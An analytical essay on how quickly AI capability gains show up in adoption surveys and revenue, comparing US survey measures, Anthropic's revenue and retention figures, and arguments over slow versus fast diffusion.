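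Firms' forecasts offer another way to look for an effect of better models. If a new model were much more useful than firms expected, more of them would adopt AI than had planned to. A working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, finds no sign of this. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The coding-agent surge, which surprised Anthropic's executives, had almost no visible effect on the share of firms using AI.

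### Who uses AI at work

Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed American workers about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Each online survey collects about 5,000 responses from adults aged 18 to 64. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 31.0% of employed adults used generative AI for their job at the end of 2024, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

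This is again a rise of about 0.4 a year in log-odds, with no acceleration over those 18 months. Including the first reading, 33.3% in August 2024, would make early growth look slower and the later rise look like an acceleration. But each quarter's figure comes from about 3,500 employed people, so chance alone can move it by 1.6 percentage points either way.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) study AI use across occupations and tasks. They could not ask each person about thousands of tasks, so they asked for the person's occupation and then showed the ten tasks that matter most in it. Respondents marked the tasks they do, then the ones they use AI for. An accountant might mark six of the ten tasks and say she uses AI for two of them. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

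Adoption is highest in management and professional occupations, particularly in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. The tasks with the highest adoption involve analysing data, interpreting information and writing.

This broadly fits the benchmark results, since models score best in computing and AI on a screen can do little manual work such as roof repair. The researchers tested the fit more closely using exposure scores, which other economists had built to predict how much AI could affect each occupation. These scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on which score is used. Lindenlaub and colleagues also found that the scores were only moderately predictive in a 2024 German survey.

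Clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs use it more. Adoption is therefore highest where AI is reasonably good at the work and workers can choose to use it, which is not necessarily where it does best on tests. Exposure scores are also predictions about tasks, so even if they had matched actual use perfectly, that would not have confirmed any particular benchmark.

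Workers in the same occupation differ widely in whether they use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. No task has an adoption rate above 70%. Two analysts who write similar reports can buy the same models, so model quality can't explain why one uses AI and the other doesn't.

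Bick and his colleagues think some of the gap comes from learning. People with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and people whose work includes one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If people must make an initial effort to learn to use AI, and that effort then helps with all their tasks, adoption would keep rising for years after models stopped improving.

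Surveys and usage records also differ substantially on which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. They attribute much of this to classifiers that have access to the chat but not the user's occupation, and so put a lawyer's contract and a scientist's article in the same category, editing.

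### Why estimates for the same months differ

Around the end of 2025, published adoption rates in the United States ranged from about 10% to almost 80%. TechInformed reports the highest, an estimate from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) provides another adoption rate, which weights firms in the Census Bureau's data by number of employees.

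| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms using AI in any function | 17–18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| FRED | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |

Much of the range in adoption estimates comes from what each survey counts. For example, an economy might have nine firms of 10 people and one firm of 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 330 of its employees use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 33% of workers use it, and 91% are employed by a firm that has adopted it.

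Most American firms are small, so the unweighted Census adoption rate mainly reflects small firms. In October 2026, it was close to the 23.3% rate among firms with one to four employees and far below the 40.7% rate among firms with 250 or more.

Both the 32% and the 78% weight firms by employment, so weighting can't explain the gap, but the surveys ask different questions of different people. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks and gives a few examples. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists eight technologies and asks about each, which reminds a firm that its call-transcription software is AI. The St. Louis Fed used the European relation between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose to predict the American rate of use for any purpose. Starting from the 10% reported on the old Census question, it predicted 45%, more than two and a half times what firms reported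 on the new question. That relation may not hold in the United States, but two special editions of the Census survey that asked more detailed questions also found higher adoption.

According to the Federal Reserve's note, some respondents may leave out trivial uses, and others may claim to use AI because it sounds good. Executives may be particularly likely to make such claims, since investors like to hear that a company uses AI.

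Firms also don't always know whether their employees use AI. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in some firms workers use AI without the firm adopting it. According to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of workers at small businesses say adoption came mostly from employees trying tools on their own, and 11% say it came from guidance by the organisation. Even before the change of name, nearly one firm in ten told the Census Bureau it didn't know whether it used AI.

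Surveys of workers also give different results. FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor* cites a Federal Reserve survey, published in May 2026, in which 25% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work in the past month. The question in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey has no time limit, so someone who used ChatGPT once in the spring can still answer yes. Its respondents also come from an online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than average, though the researchers found that its figures for ChatGPT use match those of a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses.

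Sometimes the sample explains almost all of the difference between survey results. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Their 86% adoption rate is about four times the Census rate for small firms, but people who sign up for business training are probably quicker than most to try new tools.

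These differences matter less for trends, as long as each survey keeps its question and sample the same. A survey that always misses half of all users will still show about the right growth rate while adoption is low. But comparing a 2024 figure from one survey with a 2026 figure from another is unreliable.

### How much adopters use it

An adoption rate counts light and heavy users alike, so it won't reflect the effect of better models if they mostly lead existing users to do more with AI.

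OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew about 4.4-fold between the start of 2026 and the autumn, from $30 billion to $131 billion. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose only about 1.4-fold, both overall and among large firms. Wider adoption by American firms therefore leaves a more than threefold increase unexplained. Consumers and foreign customers account for some of it, but higher spending by firms that had already adopted AI must account for a large part, as the ninefold yearly rise in spending by Anthropic's existing business customers suggests.

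Most surveys find that the typical adopter uses AI lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI and more than two thirds of executives use it regularly, but executives' use averages only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Among the Goldman Sachs owners who use AI, 18% have fully integrated it into their core operations.

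This is consistent with the surge in revenue if a small number of customers do most of the spending. Suppose 95 firms spend $1,000 a year each on AI and five spend $100,000 each. The five account for 84% of the total. If they triple their spending, the total rises 2.7-fold, but a survey of whether firms use AI would show no change.

Measures of how intensively people use AI sometimes rise, but not always. Mint reports that the share of people using generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year, even as the broader adoption rate climbed. More recently, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes workers using AI more often and saving more time with it.

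The Goldman Sachs survey also found that, among owners who use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42% between 2024 and 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%. One would expect this shift as models became more reliable with numbers, but it could equally come from owners gaining confidence, and the programme's alumni may have changed between surveys.

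Payment records don't depend on what an executive remembers or wants to claim. Ramp uses its customers' spending to calculate what share of them pay for AI. That share reached 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off, according to Mint. The Census Bureau's old survey question gave about 7% at the time. Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical of American firms, and its records leave out free tools and AI that comes bundled with other software. Like the share of firms that report using AI in a survey, the share of customers that pay for it can't rise above 100%.

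Unlike the share of firms that use AI, spending per customer has no ceiling. An index of how much the same firms spend on AI per employee each month would show heavier use that a yes-or-no question misses, although price changes would distort it as they distort revenue. Surveys could get similar information by asking people how many hours of their work AI assisted last week, and which tasks they gave it that they wouldn't have given it a year ago.

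## How long does a capability gain take to reach the economic data?

American firms and workers have adopted AI at a fairly steady pace, even though the frontier ECI began to rise faster in 2024. A long delay between capability gains and their use could explain the difference. If a better model takes years to change how people work, adoption and revenue figures for 2026 partly reflect the models of 2024 and 2025.

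### From release to reorganised work

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from capability to economic effect into stages, each with its own measure. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and experiments measure how much a product helps its users. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the last stage, in which organisations adapt.

The first delay occurs because developers test a model before they sell it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in late February 2026 and still hadn't fully released it later that spring.

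The next step, building the model into a product, can be very quick if the product already exists. Models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a finance newsletter's summary of the prospectus. But this figure doesn't show that customers found new uses for AI within six months. If a law firm has summarised contracts with Claude since 2024 and switches to the latest version, its spending on that version counts towards the 80% even if the work is the same as before.

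Individual habits change more slowly. In May 2026, 62% of American adults used generative AI, and nearly 90% of users did so every week, but only a quarter used it every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

Companies also have to check security, privacy and contracts before they approve the tools, and there are few good measurements of how long this takes. Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough upper limit for large companies. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, which ended three and a half years after the first Claude model came out. But for a company with 50,000 employees, $100,000 is only $2 per person per year, so some of these customers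 may have approved AI for only a few teams.

Reorganising work probably takes longest. The usual comparison is with electricity. The *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, notes that electricity led to a near-total redesign of production, but only very gradually, starting with the first American power plant in 1882. A factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor fairly easily. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building, which often meant waiting for a new one.

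### Do people get better with practice?

If people need time to learn how to use a model well, its benefits will keep growing after its release. Anthropic (2026) looked for such learning in the February 2026 data of its Economic Index by comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users' chats were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. (Anthropic's summary calls this a 10% higher success rate.)

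Experienced users might simply bring tasks that Claude does well. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the purpose of the chat and the user's country, the gap was 4 points.

Experienced users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and they handed over whole tasks less often. The schooling needed to understand a person's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up.

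Anthropic warns that early users may have been more technical from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. The second effect alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose Claude succeeds at 75% of tasks for half its new users and 55% for the other half, for an average of 65%. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second remain after six months, the average among them is 68%, even though no user has improved. Comparing similar tasks removes some of this effect, but two requests for a financial model can still differ greatly in difficulty.

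Following the same users over time would remove the bias caused by some users leaving. However, a user who gains six months of experience usually also gets a newer model, and either could improve her results. API customers can often stay on an older version for a while, and their results on that version would show the effect of experience alone.

### How growth can outlast progress

Suppose a new generation of models comes out each year for three years, and then progress stops. The three generations open up new markets worth 10, 20 and 40 a year. Customers take up 10% of each market in the first year, 40% by the second, 70% by the third and 90% by the fourth. Revenue in year t is then

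R(t) = Σ M_g × a(t − g)

where M_g is the size of the market that generation g opens and a(k) is the share of it that customers have taken up k years after release.

| Year | First market | Second market | Third market | Revenue | Revenue if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 39 | 47 |
| 5 | 9 | 18 | 28 | 55 | 103 |
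| 6 | 9 | 18 | 36 | 63 | 215 |

Revenue more than triples after capability stops improving, from 19 in the third year to 63 in the sixth. The largest yearly increase, 20, comes in the fourth year, the first without a better model, so a record increase in revenue does not necessarily mean that capability is improving rapidly.

The last column assumes a new generation keeps arriving every year and opens a market twice as large as the one before. In year 4, revenue is 47 with continued progress and 39 without it. Outsiders would see only one of these numbers, and either would look like strong growth. The stall becomes obvious in year 5, when revenue grows 1.4-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

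Growth slows even in the last column, from sixfold in the second year to about twofold in the sixth. A slowdown like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026 therefore does not by itself show that progress has stalled.

These results depend on slow adoption. If customers took up 50% of each market in the first year and 90% by the second, revenue in successive years would be 5, 19, 47, 63 and 63. Growth would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold in the first year without a new generation and stop the year after. Interpreting revenue therefore requires knowing whether actual adoption is closer to the slow curve or the fast one.

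### Faster than the computer and the internet

By one measure, generative AI has spread much faster than the internet or the personal computer did. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's first survey, in August 2024, nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Harvard Gazette (2024) compares this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three, the earliest year with data. The internet took about five years to reach a level similar to AI's, and the computer took about 12, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

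*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6% of adults used generative AI in 2025, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. For comparison, 75% of adults used the internet after 20 years, and 66% used computers.

The comparison makes AI's spread look more impressive than it is. In the 1980s a family had to buy an expensive machine to start using a computer, while most people can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. The comparison also counts from each technology's first mass-market product, although software developers could use GPT-3 from 2020. Counted from 2020, AI took about four years to reach 40%, only slightly less than the internet.

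*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the journal version of the study, finds that AI spread faster at work than the computer did, but by a narrower margin than in overall use. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, and AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all working hours. If those workers had average hours, AI assisted between 4% and 26% of their working time.

People took much less time to try generative AI than earlier technologies. This is weak evidence about the later delays, because a person can try a chatbot in a minute without her employer changing anything.

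### Nine times as much from the same customers

Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, which seems to show that firms move quickly through the later stages too. Anthropic takes all customers that paid at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025, except Pro and Max subscribers, and divides what they paid in the third quarter of 2026 by what they paid a year earlier. Customers who left count as zero in the later quarter, and new customers aren't counted.

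At 100% net revenue retention, growth from some customers exactly offsets losses from others. Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026) gives a figure of about 150% for Snowflake when it went public.

Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If its business revenue grew at that rate too, about 75% of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers using AI more.

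The ratio adds up all spending before dividing, so it doesn't describe a typical customer. Suppose ten firms each spend $10,000 in the first quarter. A year later, nine still spend $10,000 and the tenth spends $810,000. Retention is 900%, though nine of the ten firms haven't increased their spending. OnlyCFO recommends medians over averages for this kind of figure.

Protos criticises Anthropic for counting customers who paid as little as $1. Including them raises the ratio a lot if many firms were only testing Claude in 2025, because a firm that moves from a $1 test to a $1 million contract adds almost $1 million to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator. Recent customers also inflate the ratio. If a firm signed up two weeks before the end of September 2025 and has spent the same amount every week since, its spending appears to have grown 6.5-fold, because the earlier quarter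 includes only two weeks of spending and the later one includes 13.

Even if the ninefold increase is accurate, it could reflect old capabilities or new ones. Some customers may have tested Claude in the summer of 2025 and then spent months getting approval to use it more widely, so their spending would have grown even without a better model. Others may have bought more because Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents useful. Anthropic could help separate these effects by publishing monthly spending, grouped by when customers joined. If spending by old and new customers jumped in the same month as a release, the model would be the likely cause, but if it rose mainly with the time since a customer joined, slow adoption would explain more of the growth.

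### The dispute over slow diffusion

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, expect the later delays to last a long time whatever happens to capability. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, contrasts this view with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

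Citadel Securities, a trading firm, made a similar case in February 2026. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) summarises the firm's argument that AI may speed up its own development but that people and institutions remain slow to adopt new things.

Others argue that capable agents would remove most of the delay. An experienced engineer who joins a company reads the documents, asks questions and fits into the existing work within weeks, without the company having to redesign itself first. An agent with the same abilities could do that too, and the company could start a thousand copies at once. On this view, if AI is spreading slowly outside programming, it is mainly because models still can't do the work.

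The best evidence that capability gains reach the economic data quickly comes from programming, where revenue surged within months of what Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* calls the "November inflection point" of 2025. But programming is an unusually easy case, because programmers can often install a tool themselves, their work is already on a computer, and tests quickly reveal many mistakes. A hospital that wants an agent to update patient records has none of these advantages.

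An agent could shorten only some of the hospital's delays. Suppose the project needs three months to connect the software, six to get legal and medical approval and three to train staff. If an agent connects the software in a week and cuts training to one month, the project still takes more than seven months, down from 12. A new hospital built around AI could avoid retraining its staff, so new firms that displace old ones (the "Schumpeterian displacement" in the title of Offsetting Behaviour's post) could speed up adoption. A new hospital would still need a licence and patients who trust it.

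Evidence for slow diffusion is more convincing when everyone has access to the same models, because differences in model capability can't explain differences in use. Claude use per person varies widely among American states. From its November 2025 data, Anthropic estimated that use would become roughly equal across states in two to five years. Three months later, it revised this to five to nine years. Such a large revision after one more sample makes both estimates very uncertain, and states with different mixes of jobs may never use AI equally. But even the lower estimate is much longer than the time between model releases.

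The gap between countries is wider and grew slightly over the same period. India ranks 101st of 116 countries in Claude use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express (2026). A year's subscription at $20 a month would cost about 9% of the average annual income in India, compared with less than 0.3% in the United States. Price therefore explains part of the gap, and that part won't close with time unless incomes rise or prices fall.

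*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some of their predictions have already failed. That would weaken their case, but their forecast covers decades and could still prove right. The next kind of work that AI learns to do well would be a better test. If agents remove the delay between capability and adoption, people in that field should adopt them about as fast as programmers did, and each new field should take less time than the last. If institutions determine the speed of adoption, it should be slowest where approval and legal responsibility matter most, however good the models are.

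The evidence so far suggests that revenue can rise within months of a capability gain where workers can adopt a tool themselves, but it doesn't show that this happens elsewhere. Low adoption outside programming is weak evidence either way, because none of the six models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard expected of an employee.

### Which measures respond first, and how to estimate the delay

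A model's share of usage reacts fastest, because customers on a platform such as OpenRouter can switch in minutes. Run rates based on four weeks of sales come next, followed by quarterly revenue. Net revenue retention is much slower, since it compares quarters a year apart. If every customer doubled its spending on one day and kept it at that level, retention would stay at 200% for most of the following year.

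Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time. Quarterly revenue may therefore respond quickly to a loss of quality. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on models that people disliked and on stronger competition from GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, these effects reached revenue in less than three months. But Astra came out only in September, and OpenAI's revenue grew at about the same rate as Anthropic's that quarter.

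Usage shares don't show how fast the whole field is advancing. To measure how long progress takes to create new demand, researchers need to compare customers who get the same model at different times.

Suppose a bank chooses half of its offices at random to receive a new model in January and gives it to the rest in July. Before January, employees in both groups complete ten tasks a week with AI. In June, those in the early offices complete 20 and those in the late offices 12. Of the ten tasks gained in the early offices, eight are due to the new model and two to growth that would have happened anyway. If the gap between the groups was three tasks in February, five in March and eight in both May and June, more than half of the effect had arrived by the third month.

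With many offices and starting dates, researchers can estimate the whole adoption curve from

y(i, t) = office(i) + month(t) + β(k) + error

where y is the use of AI in office i in month t, and k is the number of months since that office got the model. The first two terms remove lasting differences between offices and changes that affect every office in the same month. β(k) is the effect k months after access, and is zero for offices still waiting. Its shape could replace the invented percentages in the three-generation example.

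If some offices get the model six months before the others, comparing them can't measure a two-year delay, because the comparison ends once every office has the model. The method is well suited to measuring delays from habits and learning, but measuring delays from reorganising work would require some offices to wait years for the model, which few companies would accept.

Developers sometimes stagger access by releasing a model in one country first or, as with Claude Mythos 5.2, by admitting only vetted organisations. Those organisations probably differ from the rest, since a company with skilled security staff is more likely to apply and to use the model well. Researchers could make a fairer comparison between organisations that joined early and similar ones that had applied but were still waiting. They would also need to check that the waiting organisations hadn't delayed other AI purchases,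 because that would make the new model's effect look larger than it was.
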